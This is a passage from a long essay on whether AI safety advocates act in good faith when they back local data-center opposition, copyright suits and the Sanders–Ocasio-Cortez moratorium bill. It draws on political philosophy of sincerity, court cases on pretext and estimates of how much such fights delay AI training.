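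The Future of Life Institute also openly recruits other constituencies. It helped bring together the signers of a declaration of AI policy priorities that includes "Keeping Humans In Charge". By Schachtel's account, about 90 political and civic leaders met in New Orleans in January 2026 to produce it, and the signers included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation. Schachtel calls this harvesting views that the organisers hadn't created. Most coalitions recruit people who already hold the views they promote, and Bannon and Beck were able to read the declaration before signing it.

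Remmelt Ellen, with his plan to fund artists' lawsuits, comes closest to the figure the accusers have in mind, but he is open about his aim. On his profile on the funding site Manifund, he says that he supports "creatives and other communities to restrict harmful AI scaling" and that he no longer counts himself an effective altruist. The account held about $13,000, which would not pay for much of a copyright suit.

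Masley says no safety leader has tried to silence him, though he is the person they would most want to silence if they were quietly relying on false statistics about data centers. This counts against a strategy of deception widely known within the movement, but it doesn't rule out a private arrangement between one donor and one campaign. Masley is also fond of the movement, and a group that was hiding something would presumably not tell him.

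Safety advocates do have a motive for such an arrangement. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares PauseAI's biggest protest, a London march of around 300 people, with a petition in one small Pennsylvania town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center. It also cites an experiment on 3,467 British adults in which human extinction was the least effective of the AI harms tested at making people willing to act. Given these findings, safety advocates may well be tempted to borrow a more popular cause. But the same figures make it hard to believe that they created that cause, since they struggle to draw large crowds for their own.

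### China and other foreign influence

In September 2026 Humans First sent an anti-data center bus tour through states with close midterm races. The tour was awkward for Republican candidates because Kremer sits on the Republican National Committee (Talcott 2026, *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*). It stopped in Brigham City, Utah. KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City* includes a photograph of an organiser there with a cardboard cutout of Kevin O'Leary, the Canadian television personality who is the lead investor in a planned 40,000-acre data center project in the surrounding county.

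Hundreds of people in Utah protested when the county approved the project in the spring. O'Leary responded that he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit, as Richards (2026) recounts in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*. Richards argues that such claims are an increasingly common tactic because tying dissent to a foreign power makes it easier to dismiss.

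Industry groups have made a more cautious version of the claim, that actors linked to China are stirring up opposition on social media. They gave Axios examples for its article *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, but admitted that they can't say precisely how many posts come from China and its proxies. The example accounts were in South Asia, Africa, Poland and Bangladesh. One from Africa complained that water pressure had collapsed near a Meta data center in Georgia, a story the New York Times had already published. The Bangladeshi ones included a Facebook page called "Indiana Life" with 44,000 followers. The people running a page like that may be working for a government, but they could as easily be posting whatever makes people in Indiana angry to earn advertising money.

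Better evidence came in late August, when the social network X announced that it had identified 200,000 accounts in suspected Chinese influence operations, and that about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy (Walker, 2026, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*). Those posts were about strain on the grid and rising electricity prices, and some had cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense. *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (WWNC, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found a China-linked operation spreading messages against data centers. Both companies have an interest in the matter, since OpenAI and the AI businesses of X's owner, Musk, need data centers. Even so, two separate findings make it likely that some Chinese operation exists.

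The campaign doesn't seem to have reached many people. Stan (2026) reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that a Clemson University researcher checked the accounts X had named and found that most had no engagement. By then, most Americans already opposed a data center in their area, and two hundred accounts with so little engagement can't explain much of that opposition.

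The most serious version of the charge comes from Jason Smith, the Republican who chairs the House tax-writing committee, who has accused American nonprofits of taking Chinese money and stirring up opposition to data centers. In June, another House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on propaganda from China, Russia and Iran. Its letter cited an estimate that opponents had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, Walker reported. That estimate measures the opponents' success and is not evidence of who paid them. Smith may have more evidence than he has made public, but showing that a nonprofit took Chinese money for some other purpose would not show that China paid for the protests.

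Local activists find the accusation insulting. Elena Schlossberg, who campaigns against data centers in northern Virginia, told Axios that she knows the opposition is real because people from all over the country contact her for help. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA said that companies always blame "outside agitators" when they want to avoid criticism. Both have an interest in the dispute, but the town petitions and the referenda of November 2026, in which local people voted, support them.

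### Hidden donors on both sides

American law makes it easy to hide a political donor. A super PAC has to name its donors, but a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may campaign on issues, does not. If a donor gives to the nonprofit, which then gives to the super PAC, voters can see only the nonprofit's name.

A safety group has done this. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from donors it would not name. Its only publicly known donor, Anthropic, gave $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors. Transformer found this ironic because Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. The money went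 to election campaigns, and no one has shown that any of it went to residents or authors.

Leading the Future has been more open about its election spending, and it had named all its donors when Transformer's article appeared. But it also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors and, in Transformer's judgment, almost certainly has secret ones. Innovation Council Action conceals its donors in the same way. Schachtel, who accuses Humans First of hiding its backers, advises a group that also conceals its donors.

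The industry's side also invokes other people's grievances. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm ran advertisements telling lawmakers that AI standards were needed to protect children, jobs and intellectual property, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. It wanted standards that would let American companies win. Its donors may sincerely care about children, but they are not the people who have been suing over chatbots and copied books.

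The campaign against Bores is harder to defend. Spitfire News reported that a co-founder of Palantir, a data analysis company, was helping to pay for attack ads against him. The ads accused Bores, a former Palantir employee, of profiting from surveillance technology that the company sells to immigration authorities. Bores says he quit over that work. A co-founder of Palantir is unlikely to think that working there disqualifies anyone from Congress. Of the campaigns here, this one comes closest to a plain pretext, and it comes from the side that accuses others of astroturfing.

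### Shown, inferred and unsupported

The accusers have shown that a safety organisation founded and financed Humans First and sought a conservative to help lead it, and that Humans First keeps the size of its debt secret. They have only inferred that the organisation meant to fool conservatives, or that it had anything to do with the group's later turn to data centers. A condition in the loan agreement or messages between the organisation and Kremer could prove either claim. Humans First could answer much of the suspicion by publishing the loan's terms.

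There is almost no evidence for the larger claims, that safety donors or the Chinese government created the local opposition. A donor could still have secretly paid some residents' group, because the law would let the donor stay anonymous. That money would have helped fund a fight that people like Spaziani had already started.

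## Whether a hidden or second motive makes a sound complaint illegitimate

Suppose a safety donor had secretly paid for a residents' campaign against a data center, and the developer's lawyer found out during the permit hearing. The lawyer would probably call the whole complaint a sham, but the aquifer would still be falling just as fast, and the permit board would have learned nothing new about the water. The discovery matters only if people who ask for a verdict, a new law or a permit to be refused owe others more than true statements.

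### Sincerity in public argument

Many political philosophers think motives affect whether a complaint is legitimate. A law forces even people who disagree with it to obey, so John Rawls, the most influential of these philosophers, thought citizens should justify laws with reasons that others could reasonably accept, an idea he called public reason. He also thought citizens should sincerely believe the reasons they offer are sufficient.

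Micah J. Schwartzman, a legal scholar, defends a duty of this kind in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011). One practical reason for such a duty is that people argue in public partly to find out who is mistaken. If Helen talks about wells but cares only about extinction, her neighbours can answer every point she makes without addressing her real concern, and she can't learn from them where her fear of extinction is mistaken.

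Schwartzman's *Judicial Sincerity* separates a judge's duty of sincerity from the stricter duty of candour. A sincere judge believes that the reasons in her opinion justify the ruling, while a fully candid judge also discloses whatever else influenced her. Schwartzman thinks that candour may be desirable but that sincere reasons are enough to make a ruling legitimate. By that standard, the Helen who owns a well may talk only about water, because she believes the water is reason enough to refuse the permit.

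In the version where Helen's complaint is a pretext, she never looked at the company's figures, so she can't sincerely believe they justify a refusal. But suppose she studies them, concludes that any board should refuse this permit, and still doesn't care about the wells. She now believes her argument, but it isn't why she came to the hearing. Michael Neblo, in *Motive Matters*, argues that motives count as well. He imagines someone who opposes affirmative action out of dislike for Black people. Reasonable people disagree about affirmative action, but Neblo doesn't count this person among them, however good the arguments he can recite.

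Neblo's example is persuasive largely because the motive is contempt for the people the policy affects. Helen, by contrast, is afraid that her neighbours will die. She is using them a little, and she may be wrong about the danger, but her motive isn't ugly just because it differs from her stated reason. Neither motive determines whether the policy is right.

Other theorists of public reason think people can support the same law for different reasons, a view they call convergence. Churchgoers may want shops to close on Sunday because it is the sabbath, and shop workers because they want a day off. Each group has a good enough reason of its own, so neither has to adopt the other's. A reader of Nat Purser's essay in Asterisk gave the example of the campaign to build more housing, which brings together libertarians, developers, young renters and some socialists, several of whom detest one another.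 The reader thought safety advocates should build the same sort of coalition.

Under convergence, Helen's reasons can differ from the farmers', but she still can't deceive them about the facts. If she exaggerates the water figures, the farmers only seem to have a reason of their own.

She can also argue honestly from beliefs she doesn't share. Rawls called this "reasoning from conjecture", and Schwartzman has defended it against the charge of insincerity. The speaker shows other people what their own beliefs imply and, in Rawls's account, admits that she doesn't hold them. Helen could tell the board that she came because of AI, but that the county's own water plan forbids a new well of this size. This would mislead nobody, and the board would still have to deal with the plan.

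In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Chrisman thinks that people who want better political debate should look for discursive integrity as well as sincerity. Discursive integrity is roughly a willingness to stand by what one has said when others ask for reasons or point out its consequences. A campaigner may mean every word she says about water at the hearing and still fall short of discursive integrity if she loses interest in the issue when the company offers to use recycled wastewater.

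### What courts ask of private claimants

Courts inquire into motive less than Neblo does. A federal judge first checks that the plaintiff faces a concrete injury, that the defendant's conduct caused it and that a ruling could remedy it. The farmers near the data center would probably meet this test. Helen, the donor, would not, because she lives three states away and a judge would probably find her fear of extinction too speculative. An organisation can't sue based only on its convictions either. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a ski resort planned for a Californian valley because the Sierra Club had asserted a long-standing interest in conservation but had not claimed that its members used the valley.

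These rules give safety advocates a reason to look for a plaintiff whose well has run dry. A court will hear that plaintiff's case, but it will probably dismiss a suit by someone who openly says she is suing to prevent an AI catastrophe before it considers the merits.

Many environmental suits also have to pass the zone-of-interests test, which requires someone challenging a federal agency's decision to be defending the kind of interest that the statute protects. The National Environmental Policy Act, for example, makes agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. A rival developer who fears only a loss of rent usually can't sue under that act, while a neighbour who will breathe the exhaust can. But a financial interest doesn't disqualify a plaintiff who also has an environmental one. In *Realty Income Trust v. Eckerd* (1977), a federal appeals court let property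 owners with an obvious financial stake raise environmental harms. The test applies to the person who sues, not to whoever pays the lawyer.

A defendant who suspects an improper purpose can bring a claim for abuse of process. The classic English case is *Grainger v. Hill* (1838). Two lenders had a ship's captain arrested over a debt that wasn't yet due, to make him give up the ship's register, without which he couldn't sail. Arrest for debt was a real legal procedure, but the lenders used it to extort something they could not lawfully obtain through it. Most American courts likewise require misuse of the procedure as well as a bad motive. A farmer who sues over a polluted well hoping to ruin the polluter has not abused the process, because a lawful judgment may ruin the polluter anyway.

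Delay is a harder purpose to defend. Federal rules forbid court filings meant to harass someone or cause unnecessary delay, and a safety donor may want delay. Still, several appeals courts are reluctant to punish a well-founded complaint for this reason. If a developer lacks a permit it needs, a delay until it gets one is hard to call unnecessary.

A dispute between hotel owners shows how far this tolerance goes. Nagle's *Alleged CEQA Abuse not Actionable under RICO Says Ninth Circuit* describes how a company called Relevant Group wanted to build three hotels in Los Angeles. Stephen Nourmand, who owned a hotel in the same neighbourhood, opposed the projects at every level from 2015 and then sued under the California Environmental Quality Act, which requires officials to study a project's environmental effects. Relevant responded by suing under RICO, the federal racketeering law, calling his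 environmental cases a shakedown.

In *Relevant Group, LLC v. Nourmand* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against Relevant, holding that a court may examine a litigant's motives only if his lawsuit was objectively baseless, and that Nourmand's suits were not. Reason's *The First Amendment Right To 'Greenmail' Developers* recounts that the judges admitted several facts suggested an improper purpose, including Nourmand's comment that a check would make his lawsuit go away. Reason complains that the court treated the success of the alleged shakedown as evidence that it wasn't one. It also points out that banks usually won't finance a project while such a suit is pending, so even a weak claim can be worth a lot of money to the person who drops it.

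The judges ruled that a bad motive alone does not defeat a claim because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which includes going to court. Most people who sue someone dislike them, so without this rule defendants could challenge the motives of nearly every plaintiff. The drawback is that a person can take money to drop an environmental complaint without anything being done for the environment.

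### Why officials have to give a real reason

Officials hold power over people who can't opt out of it, so American courts sometimes require officials to give their real reasons for a decision. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the next census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

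In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the origin of this explanation. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". He tried and failed to get a request for the data from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Justice Department. Ross then contacted the Attorney General himself, and the Justice Department's civil rights division sent a request that drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

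Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five to four on this point, concluded that the voting rights explanation seemed contrived. He sent the decision back to Ross's department, and the Trump administration soon dropped the question. Roberts accepted that an official may arrive with a policy in mind and ask lawyers to support it, and that officials usually have unstated reasons, including political ones. But the only reason Ross gave didn't explain what he did. In the terms used for Helen, Roberts would have tolerated a mixed motive but not a pretext.

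Earlier in the opinion, Roberts had found that the evidence supported Ross's decision. So Ross lost because he gave a false reason for an otherwise reasonable decision, while Nourmand escaped liability even though the judges saw signs of a bad purpose. Justice Clarence Thomas thought Ross should have won too. He objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an adequate reason was sincere. He warned that opponents of almost any policy can accuse the officials behind it of pretext, and that judges would have to investigate.

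Elected legislators usually have more freedom than a cabinet secretary, but the validity of some laws depends on their purpose. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, although states may restrict the plants for economic reasons. Vermont passed laws that would have closed the Vermont Yankee plant in 2012 unless the legislature voted to keep it open. The state's lawyers defended the laws as a way to encourage renewable power and contain costs.

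In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit judges didn't believe Vermont's stated reasons for the laws. They noted that closing the plant would do little for either goal, since it supplied only a third of the state's power and Vermont's utilities could already buy cheaper or greener electricity elsewhere. They also read what legislators had said while drafting the laws. According to The Commons' *State does not have authority to shut down Vermont Yankee*, one committee chair, Ann Cummings, heard that safety was off limits and replied, "OK, let's find another word for safety." The court struck down both laws.

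Cummings may have been right that the plant was dangerous. She looked for another word because the law didn't let her use her real reason. A safety advocate in front of a permit board is in a similar position. Congress has not reserved AI safety for the federal government in this way. If it did so and left the states in charge of land and electricity, judges might have to decide whether a state's data center moratorium was really about electricity.

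Judges disagree about how hard to look for hidden motives. In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court let Virginia keep its ban on uranium mining, although the Solicitor General called the ban a pretext for regulating the radiation hazards of later stages of production. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two colleagues warned against searching for legislators' hidden intentions. Three others agreed on the result but thought his warning went too far. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others dissented. In *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted*, Hammond (2019) describes Roberts's view as being that a court invites evasion if it looks only at a law's text.

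A county board has already accused an official of this kind of pretext in a dispute over a data center. On 19 November 2026 Kris Mayes, Arizona's attorney general, urged Cochise County to postpone any decision on a SpaceX data center, mainly because of its demand for power. Heatmap's *The Fight* reports that the county's board called her request a pretext and said her real reason was support for a statewide moratorium. But she may support a moratorium because she worries about power, in which case she wasn't hiding her real reason. To show pretext, the board would need evidence more like Ross's paper trail. Mayes had also only sent a letter, which the county was free to ignore.

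### Peter Thiel and Gawker

Private people don't have to explain themselves as Ross did, and those who only pay for a lawsuit may never have to appear in court. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist, paid for a lawsuit against Gawker Media, a news and gossip publisher. In 2007 one of its websites had reported that he was gay, which he had not made public. Five years later Gawker posted part of a secretly recorded sex tape of Terry Bollea, the wrestler known as Hulk Hogan. With Thiel's funding, Bollea sued for invasion of privacy, and in March 2016 a Florida jury awarded him $140 million.

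Two months later Thiel admitted that he had spent about $10 million on Bollea's case and others against Gawker. He said he wanted to deter such publishers more than to take revenge. Gawker filed for bankruptcy in June, and its main site closed in August. Bollea settled for $31 million in November, before any appeals court had reviewed the verdict.

Thiel apparently broke no law. English judges once punished people for funding others' lawsuits, largely to stop powerful men from harassing their enemies through the courts. Most American states have since abandoned or narrowed that rule, and investment firms now fund lawsuits for a share of the winnings. Civil rights groups needed the same freedom. In *NAACP v. Button* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Virginia could not stop the NAACP from finding plaintiffs and supplying lawyers for suits against segregation. But unlike the NAACP, whose goal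 was well known, Thiel acted in secret.

Peter Thiel's secret funding of Hulk Hogan's lawsuit against Gawker didn't make Hogan's sex tape any less private. If the jury had known about Thiel, it should, in principle, have reached the same verdict. But Gawker might have defended itself differently if it had known that a billionaire was paying and that Hogan was unlikely to run out of money. The public might also have argued sooner about whether the very rich should be able to close a publisher this way.

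The secrecy also hid a possible conflict between Thiel and Bollea. Bollea's lawyers dropped a claim that might have obliged Gawker's insurer to pay. A plaintiff who wants money usually wants an insurer involved, so dropping the claim made more sense for someone who wanted to hurt Gawker itself, although Bollea may have wanted that too.

A safety donor funding an author's copyright suit could have the same conflict with the author. The donor might want a ruling that stops companies from training on books, while the author might prefer a quick settlement. American rules of legal ethics generally allow a lawyer to take an outsider's money only if the client consents and the outsider doesn't control the lawyer's judgment. The author could therefore settle even if the donor didn't get the slowdown it had paid for. Since 2021 the federal court in New Jersey has required parties to disclose certain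 outside funders, including some who seek a result other than money.

### What Al Capone's tax conviction hid

A lesser complaint can also succeed and leave the public badly informed. In 1931 most of Chicago knew that Al Capone ran illegal breweries, bribed officials and had rivals killed. Federal prosecutors couldn't easily prove it, so they convicted him of not paying income tax. *Al Capone's Revenge* (Richman and Stuntz, 2005) uses his case to examine pretextual prosecution, in which the authorities charge someone they suspect of a serious crime with a smaller, unrelated one.

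Richman and Stuntz think it is mostly fair to a defendant to charge him with a lesser crime because he is suspected of a worse one. Capone really had evaded tax. The government can't prosecute every tax cheat, and choosing those it already suspects of something worse reduces the risk of punishing a harmless person. Prosecuting someone famous also reminds everyone else to pay their taxes. Where the practice seems unfair, Richman and Stuntz usually blame laws that criminalize too many minor acts, and would rather fix those laws than scrutinize prosecutors' motives.

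Their objection concerns the effect on people other than the defendant. When prosecutors convict a murderer of murder, voters learn that a murder took place, who did it and whether the police did their job. Voters learn none of this from a tax conviction. Other criminals also learn the wrong lesson. Richman and Stuntz suggest that mobsters learned from Capone's fate to keep their names out of the newspapers and at least pretend to pay their taxes.

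An AI company that loses a copyright case may learn a similar lesson. If it pays $1 billion for copying novels, its rivals learn to buy licences or hide their copying, not to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that loses a permit because of its cooling system learns to cool its servers differently. Voters who follow either case learn about novels or water, but not about the danger that made the safety advocate want to slow AI.

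Richman and Stuntz describe a related problem for the Justice Department after the September 2001 attacks. It charged terrorism suspects with immigration offences and other minor crimes, then wanted to tell the public how many terrorists it had jailed. But it had never proved in court that these people were terrorists, so the public had to take its word for it. Similarly, a safety advocate who helps block a data center over noise can't present the result as evidence that the public, or a judge, accepted her warning about AI.

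The comparison with Capone has limits. He had already committed worse crimes, while no AI system has caused the catastrophe that safety advocates fear, and those advocates have no more serious charge to bring under the law. Richman and Stuntz would still allow pretextual charges in terrorism cases if there is no realistic alternative. Prosecutors arguably have a duty to inform the public about crime, but private people have no such general duty. An author who sues over the copying of her own book isn't using a lesser charge, because the copying is the wrong she cares about. Richman and Stuntz's argument applies mainly to people who use her complaint as a substitute for their own.

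### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Bernie Sanders told the public much more about his reasons than Ross did. The moratorium bill he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sets out their reasons at length.

The U.S. Senate bill opens with ten findings about prominent people in technology and business. Six concern jobs, such as the forecast by Ford's chief executive that AI will eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. The ninth is Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction. The tenth is about the electricity and land that Meta's data center in Louisiana will use, and none of the ten mentions water. A second list collects calls for regulation or a pause, from Elon Musk's 2018 remark that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear weapons to a recent appeal for a ban on superintelligence.

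The moratorium would stop new projects, upgrades and work already under way, but existing data centers could keep running. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. Purser objects in Asterisk that many ordinary cloud facilities would also fit this definition, and that AI accounted for only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025.

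To lift the halt, Congress would have to pass laws that ensure all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares the wealth that AI companies generate.
- New data centers don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, and they receive no subsidies.
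- New data centers create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. In the meantime, the Secretary of Energy would report every quarter on each data center's water, power, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The reports wouldn't have to include anything about the AI models in the data centers. The bill's ban on chip exports depends on the same list of conditions.

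The halt would continue if Congress created a strict licensing system for frontier models but did nothing about union jobs. It would also continue if every new data center were clean, cheap and popular but no one reviewed the models. Since neither remedy alone would end the halt, the sponsors can't be using either AI safety or electricity bills merely as cover for the other. Someone who feared only extinction would have no reason to demand most of these conditions.

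The text and the publicity seem to differ less than Purser suggested. She inferred Sanders's priorities from the order of topics in his February statement. A reader replied under her Asterisk essay that she had passed over the newer announcement. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, describes in its first sentence a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez's remarks in the announcement start with government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills, and mention existential harm only at the end.

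Purser answered that she had deliberately chosen the February statement, and that the bill's working provisions focus as much on labour and resources as the statement did. She is right about the provisions, but the other concerns are visible in both documents, and anyone who read only the March announcement would have known that the sponsors were worried about humanity's future.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes restrictions on data-driven technology, made a harsher accusation the same month in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*. She claims that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez started with the moratorium and then gathered enough unrelated fears to build support for it. Her main evidence is that a moratorium doesn't fit those fears. Someone worried about AI safety, she argues, would require tests of models and transparency from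 developers. Someone worried about electricity bills would change how utilities divide their costs, and someone worried about jobs would welcome billions of dollars in local investment. She also finds it odd that Sanders distrusts technology billionaires except when they warn about AI.

Omaar may be right about the order, since Purser's readers noted that the export controls were added late, after the moratorium. But Roberts saw nothing improper in an official who starts with a policy and then looks for support, and members of Congress have far more freedom than Ross had. The order would matter if Sanders didn't believe the reasons he added. Purser, who opposes the bill, thinks he believes them. She mentions his conversations with Hinton and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, and his 1982 letter to President Reagan about nuclear weapons destroying all life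 on the planet.

Her point about the billionaires is also weaker than it looks. People reasonably give more weight to an admission that hurts the speaker than to one that helps him. If a tobacco executive says cigarettes cause cancer, people can take that seriously without trusting him on anything else. AI executives may exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound powerful, but that is a reason to doubt the warnings and doesn't show that Sanders doubts them.

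Omaar's best argument is that federal review of models would address AI safety more directly than a halt to construction, and that the sponsors could have proposed it alone. The sponsors would presumably reply that Congress has had years to require such a review and that companies won't accept one until somebody stops them building. In that case, the halt is a threat meant to get the other laws passed. People can think it is a bad threat without thinking the sponsors are lying.

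### Four questions about good faith

Most of what philosophers and judges ask about motive comes down to four things that a campaigner, donor or legislator could ask herself:

- Is the complaint true?
- Would you press it if it were the only thing at stake?
- If you got the remedy you are asking for, would you accept it and stop?
- Have you told the people you are asking, and the people you are helping, why you are doing this?

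Only the question about truth concerns the complaint itself. If the complaint is true and the law provides a remedy, the injured person should have it, whatever the answers to the other questions, which concern the person pressing the complaint. Someone who would not press it without another motive can make up for much of that by saying so, as Helen does when she tells the board that she came because of AI.

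The moratorium bill does reasonably well. Its sponsors are open about their reasons, and Sanders would very likely press most of them separately, since he has long campaigned for unions and against corporate power. Some of the complaints are better supported than others. Data centers have clearly raised electricity bills in some regions, but probably not by much nationally, and a list of quotations from worried eminent people doesn't establish that they are right. The remedy is the hardest part to judge. The bill states the conditions for ending its halt, which few campaigns do. But one condition is that no data center ever harms the environment. Congress may be unable to ensure that, and a sponsor who read the condition literally could refuse to lift the halt forever.

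Thiel does worse. A jury believed Bollea's complaint, and Bollea accepted a settlement. But Thiel probably didn't care about Bollea's privacy for its own sake, and he probably would not have spent $10 million against a publisher that had left him alone. He wanted to deter Gawker, and a payment from its insurer might not have done that. He also told neither the court nor the public any of this. His motive and secrecy don't give Gawker a right to publish the tape, but they give people a reason to distrust Thiel the next time he takes up someone else's cause, much as Masley expects people to distrust a safety advocate they have caught misleading them.

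An AI safety donor who secretly paid for an author's lawsuit would be hiding her role, as Thiel did, even if her motive were kinder than his. The author could still have a sound claim and take the money, but should first ask the donor what happens if the company offers to settle.

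## Whether these fights reach the systems that safety advocates fear

Suppose the permit board refuses the data center outside Helen's town. The aquifer is safe, and the farmers have what they wanted. But Helen also fears the models the company wants to train, so she needs to ask how much of the danger from AI remains when a claimant wins everything she asked for. The farmers deserve their water whatever the answer is, but a safety advocate needs to know it to decide where to put her money and time. The answer differs for a permit, a copyright suit and an injury suit.

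### Where a refused data center goes

A company that is refused permission for a data center still has its chips and money, and can try to build elsewhere. Masley points out that a data center for training mostly needs power and empty land, and that all the data center buildings of 2028 will together cover about as much ground as Disney World. Power is scarcer than land, but counties compete for projects that other counties have turned away. His impression is that the big AI companies mostly go elsewhere rather than fight local opposition. They also spend little of their revenue on countering it, which he takes as a sign that they aren't very worried. The AI Now Institute, which supports the opposition, also describes developers moving to adjacent districts with weaker protections.

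Whether a refused data center was meant for training or inference also matters. Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks or months, so companies put them together on a few enormous campuses. These can be in a desert, because no customer is waiting for a reply. Inference serves customers, and companies spread it over many sites, some of them near cities so that answers arrive quickly. Masley thinks frontier training happens at maybe a dozen campuses, most of them far from anyone who would object, though Elon Musk's site in Memphis is an exception. Blocking one of these campuses would matter more than blocking an ordinary data center, but Masley knew of no case where opponents had done it.

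Training and inference sites overlap in function. Companies can use many of the same chips for both, and they increasingly have AI models write code and run experiments for the next model, which is also inference. A shortage of inference computing could therefore slow research as well as service to customers. But a company short of chips can serve its own researchers first and make customers wait.

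According to Masley, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts predictions of sudden catastrophe, estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. That is roughly a tenth of one percent of a year's progress. The estimate assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere, which Masley considers unrealistic. If they build some of them in other places, the delay is shorter.

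Masley doesn't give the rest of the arithmetic, and the result must depend heavily on the state. If a state would have received 2 percent of the country's new data centers in a given year, and companies cancel them rather than build elsewhere, national construction falls behind by 2 percent of a year, or about a week. For a state with 15 percent, the delay is nearly eight weeks. AI progress would slip by less, because it also depends on better algorithms and on the chips companies already have. Under any of these assumptions, one state's ban would not gain safety advocates years, though a ban in Texas would delay AI much more than one in Vermont.

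Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) reports that in August Texas Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centers while the state carries out an audit. Texas has been one of the main places for developers to go after a refusal elsewhere, so the freeze made relocation harder, though not impossible. A developer that brings its own gas turbines may not need the grid, but its neighbours would then be exposed to the kind of exhaust that people in Memphis complained about. The freeze also lasts only until the end of the audit, which concerns the grid rather than AI models.

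Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, expects developers to keep relocating. In *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers* (2026), he predicts that some states will lose investment to others after the midterm elections, and that AI will get more expensive as developers accept worse sites and wait longer for electricity. A commenter on *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, had dismissed land-use limits for a related reason, arguing that high rents drive out poor tenants but not rich ones, and that AI companies can afford to pay.

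Local victories could even make the training that continues harder to monitor. Masley considers it lucky that training a frontier model currently takes a few huge campuses that give off a lot of heat, because inspectors can find them. New York's size threshold gives developers a reason to split one large project into several small ones. If enough developers did that and learned to train models across the scattered sites, a government that later wanted to monitor training would have many more buildings to check.

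### What a national halt adds

A nationwide halt would prevent developers from moving their projects to another state. The AI Now Institute calls the local fights a collective action problem because developers can move in this way, and because a data center in one town can raise electricity bills throughout a utility's territory. It thinks the federal government could solve the problem.

The bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is the best case for this approach. But because existing data centers could keep running, a company could still devote most of its present chips to one very large training run. The halt would limit how much computing power American companies own, but not how they use it. The bill affects the models themselves only through its conditions for lifting the halt, which include sweeping AI safety legislation, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats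 a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). New York and Texas have no such requirement.

Other countries could still build data centers, so much would depend on the bill's restrictions on exporting chips. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, would target chips directly. He argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters want a pause on AI itself. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and developers need those chips wherever they build. Limits on chips would therefore address relocation better than limits on land, though people whose wells or electricity bills are affected have no legal claim to such limits.

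### What Anthropic changed after *Bartz*

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had downloaded pirated copies of books, then bought millions of printed ones, many second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away.

Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but its pirated library was not. He reasoned that the model turned the books into something very different, and he compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Scanning a purchased book was also fair use, since Anthropic had replaced a paper copy with a digital one and hadn't given it to anyone else. The authors hadn't alleged that Anthropic's model, Claude, reproduced their books for its users, so Alsup didn't rule on that.

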